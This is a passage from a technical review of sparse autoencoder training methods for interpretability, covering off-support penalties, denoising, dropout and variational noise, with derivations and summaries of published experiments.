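| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
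| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 | 0.659 | 0.658 |

The off-support penalty raised the mean score in all 18 combinations, by 0.008 to 0.128. The standard deviation between seeds was never above 0.003, so most of these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were large for the ViT, moderate for CLIP and small for SigLIP2. An ordinary L1 penalty on all the latents in the mask, tested at one setting, damaged reconstruction much more and reached a lower peak score.

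Lowering $k$ also raises the score, but it worsens reconstruction. With plain TopK, CLIP on ImageNet scored 0.464 at $k = 64$ and 0.498 at $k = 32$, while explained variance fell from 0.824 to 0.775. Adding the off-support penalty at $k = 64$ raised the score to 0.505 and left explained variance at 0.824. In five of the six pairs of model and image collection, the penalty at $k = 64$ beat plain TopK at $k = 32$ on both measures.

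The choice of penalty strength favours the new methods. For every combination, Jacquier and colleagues picked the $\lambda$ with the highest monosemanticity score on validation images, provided that reconstruction got no worse. They then reported the same score on test images. Testing on new images guards against overfitting to the validation set, but it cannot show that the score measures the right thing. The similarities used in the score also come from the same model outputs that the SAE decomposes. However, the gains held over a broad range of $\lambda$.

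Class purity is a more independent check because it was not used to choose $\lambda$. It is the share of images activating a latent that belong to the most common ImageNet class among them. At $k = 32$, the off-support penalty raised it from 0.244 to 0.384 for the ViT, from 0.220 to 0.278 for CLIP and from 0.285 to 0.310 for SigLIP2. However, purity and monosemanticity are both averages over latents, so they could rise if a few latents became very broad while the others became narrow. Jacquier and colleagues do not report how often individual latents were active.

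The ratio penalty did less for interpretability, but it gave slightly higher explained variance than plain TopK in all 18 combinations. Reconstruction also got worse by a smaller amount when the SAE kept fewer latents than in training, because the largest latents held more of the signal. For the same reason, a classifier restricted to the few strongest latents on each image was more accurate, although all the SAEs reached about the same accuracy once the classifier could use more latents. When the SAE kept more latents than in training, both penalties prevented the rise in error seen with plain TopK. However, the ratio penalty tended to increase the number of dead latents, while the off-support penalty tended to reduce it.

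Neither interpretability measure tests whether a latent is active on all the images that show its concept. This matters if $k$ is too small, because TopK then drops some latents whose features are present, like latent 3 on input A, and the off-support penalty trains them not to respond to those features. Their remaining activations would look purer, but they would miss more cases where the feature is present. An experiment on synthetic data could measure this, since the true features are known, but Jacquier and colleagues did not run one. They also did not test any language model, or check whether changing the latents altered a vision model's behaviour.

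## Noise and dropout applied to the activations

The regularisers described so far act on the latents. Another group changes the encoder's input by adding random noise to each activation or setting some of its entries to zero. The effect on the loss is fairly easy to work out, but hardly anyone has tested these methods on language models.

### Denoising and augmentation

Let $\varepsilon$ be random noise and let $f$ stand for the whole SAE, encoder and decoder together. Two training losses are possible:

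$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(x+\varepsilon) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aug}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x+\varepsilon) - f(x+\varepsilon) \rVert_2^2.$$

Denoising gives the SAE a corrupted activation and trains it to reconstruct the clean one, so it must remove the noise. Augmentation treats the corrupted activation as another training example, so the SAE must reconstruct the noise as well. Both make training noisier, but they change the number of active latents in opposite directions.

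### What Gaussian noise adds to the loss

*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) restates a result from Bishop (1995). If a network receives inputs with a little Gaussian noise but has to produce the clean answer, its average loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert^2$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each entry, $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and $\lVert J \rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The formulas below, which apply Bishop's result to SAEs, are derived here and do not come from a published paper.

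Suppose the noise is too weak to switch any latent on or off, so the set of active latents $S$ stays the same. The SAE is then linear around $x$, and

$$f(x+\varepsilon) = \hat{x} + J\varepsilon, \qquad J = \sum_{i \in S} d_i\, w_i^{\top},$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder row of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its feature direction. In denoising, the error is $(x - \hat{x}) - J\varepsilon$. In augmentation, it is $(x - \hat{x}) + (I - J)\varepsilon$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The noise averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish when one squares these errors and takes the mean:

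$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aug}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert I - J \rVert^2.$$

The meaning of these terms is clearest when every feature direction has length 1 and every encoder row equals its feature direction, an arrangement known as tied weights. For activations with $n$ entries,

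$$\lVert J \rVert^2 = |S| + \sum_{i \neq j \in S} \cos^2(d_i, d_j), \qquad \lVert I - J \rVert^2 = n - |S| + \sum_{i \neq j \in S} \cos^2(d_i, d_j).$$

The sums count each pair of active latents twice. Denoising works like an L0 penalty of $\sigma^2$ per active latent, plus a penalty on overlap between latents that are active together. Augmentation has the same overlap penalty but lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$ per active latent, because an extra latent helps reconstruct the noise.

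The table gives the added cost for $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, 50 active latents and activations with 768 entries.

| Procedure | All cosines 0 | All cosines 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.500 | 0.745 |
| Augmentation | 7.180 | 7.425 |

The overlap adds 0.245 to the loss under both procedures, which in the denoising case increases the original 0.5 by about half. Many small cosines add up because 50 latents form 2,450 ordered pairs. Adding a latent at right angles to the other 50 raises the loss by 0.01 under denoising and lowers it by 0.01 under augmentation. If the new latent instead has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the others, it raises the loss by 0.02 under denoising and leaves it unchanged under augmentation.

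Under denoising, a latent is worth keeping only if it lowers the squared error by more than $\sigma^2$. In the one-latent example used earlier for L1 and L0, the cut-off is therefore a value of $\sigma = 0.1$.

A TopK SAE has $k$ active latents whenever at least $k$ have positive values. $|S|$ is then constant, so only the overlap part can change, and with tied weights denoising and augmentation put exactly the same pressure on the dictionary. Noise penalises only pairs of directions that are active on the same input, so its pressure is narrower than that of explicit overlap penalties, discussed later, which can compare every pair in the dictionary.

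### Separate encoder weights

Most SAEs do not tie their weights, so a latent's encoder row can differ from its decoder direction. Suppose the encoder row is $w = d + u$, where $d$ is the feature direction and $u$ is at right angles to it. Without noise, $u$ can be nonzero without adding to the loss, and Brzozowski and Chung remove this freedom by constraining the encoder. With noise, the latent also picks up the noise along $u$, which adds $\sigma^2 \lVert u \rVert^2$ to the loss under both procedures. Noise therefore pulls the encoder towards the decoder unless $u$ is useful, for example because it cancels interference from an overlapping feature.

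The second effect occurs only in denoising, and it is another form of shrinkage. Suppose the encoder row is $c\,d$, with no bias, and the latent's correct value has a mean square of $A$. The average loss is $(1-c)^2 A + c^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest at

$$c = \frac{A}{A + \sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a latent with values around 1 shrinks by 1 per cent, while one with values around 0.2 shrinks by 20 per cent. With augmentation, the minimum is at $c = 1$, so there is no shrinkage.

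Neither procedure can distinguish between two SAEs that compute the same function. Splitting a latent into two half-strength copies, as in the earlier example, leaves both $J$ and the loss unchanged. Noise can narrow the choice between dictionaries that reconstruct differently, but it can't remove duplicates like these.

### When noise switches latents on and off

The derivation no longer holds when noise changes which latents are active. Without such changes, though, the penalty on $|S|$, like any plain L0 penalty, would give training no useful gradient. Random noise provides one by blurring the threshold.

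The table shows the average squared change in the value of one latent with a unit encoder row when the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Value before ReLU, without noise | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0001 |
| −0.1 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0076 |
| 0.2 | 0.0096 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 |

The noise has no effect on a latent whose value is far below zero. When the value is far above zero, the latent passes on all of the noise, and the change equals $\sigma^2$. In between, the penalty rises smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it by lowering a weak latent's value until the latent is safely off. This smooth region is only a few multiples of $\sigma$ wide, and a latent well above it gets almost no gradient from this term.

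Bricken and colleagues report that adding the Jacobian term to the loss directly, with no noise, produced no sparsity. This is probably because a direct penalty on $\lVert J \rVert^2$ can shrink the weights of active latents but gives no gradient for turning a latent off. A loosely related experiment also gives no reason to prefer the direct penalty. *SOSAE* (Modi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared small TopK autoencoders for images with and without a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian. A classifier that used the hidden units as input was less accurate with the penalty on all four image collections. For instance, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 96.3 per cent on handwritten digits and from 22.7 to 19.5 per cent on a set of 100 kinds of object.

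In a TopK SAE, noise changes the latents' values and can also change which latents are selected, by reversing the order of the last one selected and the first one left out. In the four-latent example from the previous section, TopK with $k = 2$ keeps values of 2.0 and 1.2 on input A and drops a value of 0.7. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ reverses the order of 1.2 and 0.7 only about once in 5,000 draws. On input B, second place goes to a latent with a value of 0.1, just ahead of one with 0.05, and the same noise reverses these two 36 per cent of the time. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that noise inside the SAE, the subject of the next section, also acts first on which latents enter the top $k$.

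### Sparse codes from noise alone

The main experimental evidence that denoising produces sparsity comes from images. Trenton Bricken and his colleagues trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons on 50,000 small photographs, using either the raw pixels or 256-number summaries from another vision network. They added Gaussian noise to each input and trained the autoencoder to rebuild the clean version, without an L1 penalty or any limit on the number of active neurons.

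The more noise Bricken and colleagues added, the fewer neurons were active on each image. The neurons' biases all settled at about the same negative value, and their encoder rows at about the same length. An autoencoder with one bias shared by all neurons did almost as well. In effect, the network had learned a single threshold, much like the one that BatchTopK SAEs use after training. No neurons were dead at this stage. When they gradually removed the noise and kept training, the code stayed sparse.

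Bricken and colleagues explain this without assuming that the noise is small. They split its effect into three parts:

- ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise, so noise raises a neuron's average value. The shift is largest at the threshold, which favours neurons that are clearly on or clearly off.
- Noise disturbs active neurons more than inactive ones, which favours neurons that are usually off.
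- Neurons with similar encoder rows pick up the same noise, and their errors add up when both are active. This favours neurons that respond to different parts of the input.

The second and third parts correspond to the L0 and overlap terms derived above. (The paper's printed formula overstates the disturbance to an inactive neuron, because it leaves out the distance to the threshold, but the conclusion still holds.)

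Individual neurons also became easier to recognise. At moderate noise levels, many learned to detect edges at particular positions and angles, or bright spots with dark surrounds. Bricken and colleagues judged by eye that these neurons resembled cells in the visual system of animals. An L1 penalty produced the edge detectors but not the spot detectors.

Noise had no clear advantage over L1 or TopK for choosing the sparsity level. With all three, sparser codes reconstructed new images less well and had more dead neurons. Noise also did not guarantee sparsity. On the 256-number summaries, plain gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches found a solution with half the neurons active, apparently because the noise averaged out across each batch. The Adam optimiser found the sparse solution, but in one long run 92 per cent of the neurons died after the loss had stopped improving.

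At high noise levels, reconstructions lost detail. This drawback also appeared in other networks, including a small three-layer language model. Bricken and colleagues added noise to the inputs of each layer's neurons for the first 200,000 of 1.7 million training steps. The table shows the share of neurons active in each layer at the end of training, and how well the model predicted new text.

| Noise, σ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Loss on new text | Accuracy |
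|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 3.048 | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 3.002 | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 3.011 | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 3.134 | 42.0% |

Moderate noise made the layers much sparser, and only the highest noise level made predictions worse. But in AlexNet, an image classifier, accuracy on new images fell from 82 to 62 per cent, even though the noise had stopped long before training ended. The sparsity in AlexNet came from dead neurons.

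These results show that denoising can replace an explicit sparsity penalty, but they are weaker evidence about interpreting language models. Most of them concern images, and in the language model the noise changed the network itself, which could adapt its features to the noise. An SAE works on a network that has already finished training, which makes noise more effective in one respect. When Bricken and colleagues added noise deep inside a network, the earlier layers learned to produce very large values, which made the noise relatively small. An SAE can't change the size of the activations it receives. Because the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the activations, a value of $\sigma$ means little without knowing how large they are.

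### Dropout

Dropout sets random entries of the activation to zero. If it keeps each entry with probability $q$ and divides the survivors by $q$, the average of each entry is still $x_j$. Its variance is

$$\frac{x_j^2}{q} - x_j^2 = x_j^2\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Dropout is therefore a kind of noise whose strength depends on the activation. Gaussian noise disturbs every entry equally, while dropout disturbs large entries most and leaves zeros alone. For denoising with a fixed set of active latents, the added cost is

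$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j x_j^2\, \lVert J_j \rVert_2^2,$$

where $J_j$ is column $j$ of the Jacobian and describes how strongly the reconstruction depends on entry $j$. The cost is highest when the SAE relies on a few large entries.

Suppose a feature of strength 1 is present and one latent with tied, unit-length weights detects it. If the feature direction lies along a single neuron, dropout with a keep rate of 0.9 adds $1/9$, or about 0.111, to the loss. If the direction is spread equally over 100 neurons, it adds only 0.0011. Dropout therefore penalises latents that depend on one neuron more than latents that combine weak evidence from many. This bias does little harm if the network stores its features in superposition, with directions spread over many neurons, but it would be a handicap in a layer where single neurons carry clear meanings.

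Language model activations often have a few entries far larger than the rest. With a keep rate of 0.9, dropout adds noise with a variance of 278 to an entry of 50, but only 0.11 to an entry of 1. If the large entry hardly varies between inputs, the decoder bias can supply it and the encoder can learn to ignore it. Subtracting the mean activation before applying dropout removes most of this noise, and Simon and colleagues recommend centring the activations for other reasons.

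These formulas are only a rough guide to real dropout. A keep rate of 0.9 adds noise whose squared length averages 11 per cent of the activation's squared length, and this will often change which latents are active.

### A test on language models

*Beyond Sparsity* (Pan, Wang and Lei, 2025), a workshop paper, applied dropout to the inputs of TopK SAEs for two small language models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, to reduce redundancy. The paper's poster shows, for example, two latents in the same SAE that are both described as "words ending in 'ing'", with automated interpretability scores of 0.56 and 0.57. Duplicates take up places in the dictionary that other features could use. They also distort the average interpretability score, because the same easy pattern is counted several times.

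The procedure is denoising, added to ordinary training. If $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction from the corrupted activation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} + \beta\,\lVert x - \hat{x}' \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is an auxiliary loss.

According to the poster, only 85 per cent of the features in standard TopK SAEs are unique. This may be close to the best case, since the poster's chart, which shows the share of features left after removing duplicates for different values of $k$, has a scale from 60 to 85 per cent.

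Pan and colleagues measure diversity in three ways. Feature coverage compares the dictionary with a reference bank of $B$ directions $g_b$. It is the share of them that have a close match among the SAE's feature directions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos(g_b, d_j) > \tau\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the best cosine exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. This resembles the recovery score for synthetic data, except that nobody knows whether the reference directions are correct. If they come from other SAEs, coverage partly measures agreement with those SAEs.

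The other two measures use the latents' written descriptions. A text-embedding model turns each description into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. Semantic volume is

$$\log\det(V^{\top}V + \epsilon I),$$

where $V$ contains these vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. For two unit vectors in a plane with cosine $c$, the determinant is about $1 - c^2$. The volume is 0 if the descriptions are unrelated and −1.66 if their cosine is 0.9, and it falls much further if they are identical.

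Effective rank measures how many independent directions the descriptions occupy. If $p_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, scaled to sum to 1, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6, because one direction dominates.

Pan and colleagues report that dropout improved all three measures. The size of the improvements is hard to judge because the results appear only in charts. The effective-rank chart's scale runs only from 78 to 84, so that gain is probably under 10%. The coverage chart's scale ends at 0.25, which suggests that the SAEs matched at most about a quarter of the reference directions, with or without dropout.

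The abstract by Pan and colleagues describes the features as "more interpretable", but the poster claims only that interpretation scores did not get worse. The weaker claim is safer, particularly because Chanin's audit found that automated interpretability scores barely distinguish between similar SAEs. The poster also lists better reconstruction as a finding but gives no figure. An extra training term usually slightly increases the ordinary reconstruction error, so an improvement would suggest that standard training had stopped at a poor solution. This is possible, especially where many latents are dead.

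The derivation gives no clear reason to expect fewer duplicates. The overlap term discourages latents with similar directions from being active together. But if two near-copies compete for one place in the top $k$, noise can swap them without harming the reconstruction, whereas swapping two different latents makes it worse. Noise could therefore encourage duplicates.

More diverse latents are also not always better. Even a dictionary of random directions contains almost no duplicates, and a feature that forms a curve may need several latents with similar directions. The poster doesn't report the dropout rate, the value of $\beta$, the spread between training runs, or any test of whether the latents affect the model's output. Its results justify a larger experiment, but not yet using dropout by default.

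No later study seems to have tested Gaussian noise or dropout on the inputs of language-model SAEs, or compared denoising with augmentation. The closest work to augmentation is *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which uses natural variation instead of random noise. It trains TopK SAEs on activations from diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over many steps. The activations come from texts with widely different shares of masked tokens, and each activation is its own reconstruction target. The latents' values varied by less than 15 per cent between masking levels, but there was no SAE trained at a single level for comparison, so this result doesn't show that the variety in training made the latents more stable.

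*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout in small networks trained on an artificial logic task reduced the effective number of features by up to 50 per cent. It suggests that each feature spreads over more neurons, which makes it robust to dropout but leaves room for fewer features. A network can rearrange its features in this way while it trains. This result doesn't settle how dropout on only an SAE's inputs would affect the SAE, because the network's features would stay the same.

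### How stable latents are when the input changes

Training with noise should make latents less sensitive to small changes in the activation. Whether this would be useful depends on how stable the latents of ordinary SAEs already are.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this with synonyms in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model wrote 50 versions of each short text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Li and colleagues then compared the most active latents at the last token of the original text with those at the last token of each new version.

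| Language model and number of latents | Share of top latents that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% |

One synonym therefore replaced about 30 per cent of the latents in the top group. But Li and colleagues also followed the five latents with the highest values on each text, and none switched off. The turnover must be among weaker latents, as the example of inputs A and B would suggest. Someone comparing whole sets of latents would notice the change, but it would hardly be visible from the strongest latents alone. Single tokens chosen by a search algorithm to disrupt the latents had a much larger effect, although linear probes on the raw activations still classified the topic of the text almost as reliably as before.

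The synonym test can't show how much of the turnover is due to the SAE, because a synonym also changes the network's activation, and some latents should respond to small differences in meaning. A fairer measure would compare the turnover with how far the activation moved.

A second test measures how often a latent responds to new examples of the text it seems to represent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Because the method needs no written description of the latent, a bad description can't lower the score.

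The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These latents seem easy to interpret from the examples that activate them, but they fail to activate on much similar text. Poor test passages do not seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 per cent of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it.

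The true share of insensitive latents may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active and latents that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79 per cent of latents in the million-latent SAEs. In all seven kinds of SAE tested, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, and the synonym results for Gemma also show a small decline with size.

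Both tests would suit an SAE trained with noise, but no published work seems to have used them that way. Noise should help most with latents whose values lie close to the threshold, since training would push them clearly above or below it. It would probably help less with a latent that fails to activate on whole kinds of relevant text. Gaussian noise moves an activation equally in all directions, whereas a change of wording moves it along a few directions that the network uses. Corrupting the text itself is closer to a change of wording. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), which calls the latents from current training methods brittle, corrupts the text by masking tokens, as a later section covers.

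A robust network's activations may also be easier for an ordinary SAE to reconstruct. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs for two versions of a language model, one of them trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. The SAEs received no noise. Reconstruction error was 1.129 for the robust version and 1.160 for the standard one, and the ranges over three training runs did not overlap. The difference is small, and achieving it requires changing the network, which is not an option when the goal is to interpret an existing model.

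## Noise and dropout applied to the latents

Noise can also be added to an SAE's latents, after the encoder. Noise added before TopK selection can change which latents are active, while noise added afterwards changes only their values. Dropout after the selection removes some of the selected latents at random. The effects of these methods range from ruined reconstruction to no change.

### Noise before the selection

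Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and all but 50 of them are zero on some input. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises about 0.26 per cent of the zeros, or 42 latents, above $2.8\sigma$. Suppose the SAE then keeps only the $k = 50$ largest values. If ten of the true latents are strong enough to always be kept and the other 40 have a value of $2\sigma$ before the noise, only about 8 of those 40 stay in the top 50, and latents that represent nothing in the input take the other 32 places.

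Variational SAEs add noise at this point deliberately. They borrow from the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each latent a mean $\mu_i$ and a noise level $\sigma_i$, and whose decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The loss includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far each distribution is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\big).$$

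Noise was meant to limit how much information one latent can carry. A latent whose mean varies across tokens with variance 1 can carry at most 3.3 bits when $\sigma = 0.1$ and half a bit when $\sigma = 1$. Fine distinctions between near-identical latents should disappear first, leaving more general ones.

Zachary Baker and Yuxiao Li test this idea in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents and $k = 256$ on 512-dimensional activations from a one-layer language model, using 13 random seeds for each main configuration.

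Baker and Li first show that the public code for these SAEs, by default, fixes every $\sigma_i$ at 1 and never draws a sample. The KL term is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \mu_i^2$, so the model is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty on its latents. In training, the public code and a TopK SAE with this penalty still gave different results until Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the decoder's initial scale. With three of the five matched, explained variance was 0.828 for one and 0.846 for the other, and matching all five reduced the difference to 0.0003. Researchers who compare a new regulariser with somebody else's baseline code could easily mistake a gap of 0.018 for an effect of the regulariser.

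The L2 penalty itself lowered explained variance from 0.900 to about 0.846 and made the latents' activity much more even. The share of latents that TopK selected less than a tenth as often as it would under equal use fell from 75 per cent to almost zero. Latents that are used evenly aren't necessarily general or interpretable, though. Baker and Li point out that a component of size $c$ adds $c^2$ to the penalty when one latent represents it, but only $c^2/2$ when two latents with the same direction share it equally, so the penalty slightly favours duplicates.

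### What sampling does to reconstruction

When Baker and Li turned on sampling and let the encoder learn the noise levels, explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.329, even with a KL weight of only 0.0001. Removing the KL term raised explained variance only to 0.351, so about 96 per cent of the drop came from the sampling.

They then ran the same token through one trained encoder twice, with different noise each time. The two passes shared roughly 50 of their 256 selected latents, compared with 32 for two random selections. About a quarter of the latents selected in a pass had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of the noise.

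In an ordinary trained TopK SAE, the typical gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out was 0.0001, while the code's minimum noise level was about 0.05. The noise displaced even latents at the top of the ranking, and losing those does a lot of harm. The small gap alone doesn't explain the damage, since swapping two latents of nearly equal value usually does little harm.

The table shows explained variance for different starting levels of noise, with BatchTopK and JumpReLU for comparison.

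| Starting noise, σ | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | L0 of JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.921 | 270 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.785 | 270 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.623 | 0.707 | 268 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.483 | 0.635 | 331 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.340 | 122 |

For TopK and BatchTopK, reconstruction got worse as the selection of latents became less stable. JumpReLU's reconstruction also got worse as the noise grew, even though at moderate noise its L0 stayed near the target of 256 and two passes agreed on about 83 per cent of the active latents. Noise in the latents' values probably explains part of this loss. At high noise, JumpReLU's L0 also moved away from the target.

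These conditions are extreme for an SAE, since with $k = 256$ one latent in eight is active and there are half as many active latents as dimensions. A much smaller $k$ might leave wider gaps between the selected latents and the rest, but a larger dictionary would also contain more zeros that noise could raise. Baker and Li tested only one model, layer, dictionary size and $k$ in these experiments, so the exact losses may differ in other settings.

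Their evidence on interpretability is even more limited, as it comes from a single pair of SAEs for Pythia 70M. The fixed-variance version scored higher on SCR than a TopK SAE reduced to the same number of live latents (0.102 against 0.020), but lower on TPP (0.106 against 0.191). In a later audit, Chanin found both measures unreliable.

### Noise after the selection

Noise that enters after the selection can't change which latents are active, and its effect on the loss is easy to calculate. Let $S$ be the set of active latents and $\tilde z_i$ the noisy value of latent $i$, with an average equal to the true value $z_i$. If the noise is independent for each latent, the cross terms vanish and the average squared error is exactly

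$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{Var}(\tilde z_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2.$$

*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) derives this formula for any autoencoder with a linear decoder. The SAE calculations below build on it but do not come from a published paper.

The noise resembles a different penalty depending on how it varies with the latent's value. The last column shows what happens if the SAE doubles a latent's value and halves the length of its feature direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

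| Variance of the noise | Added cost per active latent | With directions of length 1 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2 \lVert d_i \rVert^2$ | L0 penalty | A quarter of the cost |
| $s\,z_i$ | $s\,z_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2$ | L1 penalty | Half the cost |
| $\frac{1-q}{q} z_i^2$ (dropout) | $\frac{1-q}{q} z_i^2 \lVert d_i \rVert^2$ | L2 penalty | The same cost |

Constant noise on the latents with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds a penalty of 0.5 when 50 latents are active and their directions have unit length. Denoising the inputs adds the same penalty if all the active directions are at right angles. With noise on the latents, however, overlap between directions adds nothing to the penalty, because each latent's noise is independent.

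This L0 penalty barely affects training, because it is normally constant in a TopK SAE and provides no useful gradient in a ReLU SAE. JumpReLU's method of training thresholds could use the penalty, but $\sigma^2$ would then play the same role as $\lambda$ while also making training noisier.

If the directions can have any length, the noise does produce a gradient, but training can escape the cost by enlarging the latents and shrinking the directions. This is the reverse of the way an SAE evades an L1 penalty. An L2 penalty on the latents, like the one in the KL term, blocks the escape. Suppose its weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta$ and a latent has a root-mean-square value of $a$ when it is active and its direction has length 1. Scaling the latent by $c$ and the direction by $1/c$ gives an average cost, each time the latent is active, of

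$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta a^2 c^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}, \qquad \text{with a minimum of } \sigma a \sqrt{2\beta}.$$

The minimum is proportional to $a$, so the combination acts much like an L1 penalty. Two duplicates that each contribute half as much incur the same total penalty as one latent.

The published experiments on constant noise are old and involve small networks. Poole and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with noise on the inputs, then used them to initialise a classifier, which made 145 errors on the test images. Adding Gaussian noise to the hidden units during the autoencoder's training raised the number of errors to 159, while dropout lowered it to 138. Poole and colleagues say the Gaussian noise "simply does weight decay", which fits the formula, since the directions in their networks had no fixed length.

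### Dropout of the selected latents

As the table shows, dropout with a keep rate of $q$ adds a penalty of $(1-q)/q$ times the sum of the squared contributions, where a latent's contribution is $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$. Rescaling doesn't change the contributions, so the SAE can't reduce this penalty by changing the lengths of its directions.

The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by storing duplicate latents. One latent that contributes 2 incurs a penalty of $2^2 = 4$. Two latents with the same direction that contribute 1 each incur a total penalty of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and four that contribute 0.5 each incur a total of 1. Duplicates help because losing one of them removes only part of the signal.

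Dropout also shrinks the latents. For a single latent with a correct value of $a$, minimising

$$(a - z)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\,z^2$$

gives $z = qa$. With a keep rate of 0.9, strong and weak latents alike lose 10 per cent of their value, whereas L1 takes the largest share from weak ones.

In a TopK SAE, a duplicate latent takes a place in the top $k$ that another latent could have used. Suppose the features are orthogonal, the keep rate is 0.9, and one latent has a correct value of 2. After allowing for shrinkage, a second copy of this latent lowers the loss by 0.19, while a separate latent for a feature of strength $b$ lowers it by $0.9b^2$. The duplicate therefore lowers the loss more when $b$ is below about 0.46. An SAE trained this way would tend to give up weak features to store strong ones twice. Nested dictionaries, which leave out latents in a fixed order, create different incentives.

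The closest theoretical support is Mianjy, Arora and Vidal's *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018), which proves that dropout on the hidden units of a linear autoencoder with tied weights leads to an optimum where all the units' weight vectors have the same length. In the paper's simplest example, two hidden units represent a single number, and at every minimum both have weights of equal size, even though the network needs only one of them. But the networks in the paper have no ReLU, no limit on the number of active units and no sparsity penalty, any of which could change the outcome.

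Some evidence suggests instead that dropout discourages duplicate latents. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) mentions work that associates dropout with less correlated hidden units, although the connection is not fully established, and duplicates that are always active together would be perfectly correlated. *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) describes sparse activity as a side effect of dropout in an autoencoder with 256 ReLU units, with dropout also applied to the inputs. These networks did not have a fixed number of active units, so a duplicate did not take another unit's place. No published experiment seems to have applied random dropout to the selected latents of a language-model SAE and counted the duplicates.

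### Noise that adapts to each input

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Yin Lu and colleagues make a more favourable case for noise. Their model, VAEase, is a VAE with one change that stops noise in unused latents from reaching the decoder.

An ordinary VAE has trouble switching a latent on for some inputs and off for others. The KL term is zero when a latent has mean 0 and $\sigma = 1$, so an unneeded latent turns into pure noise. With a linear decoder, that noise adds

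$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}{2\gamma}$$

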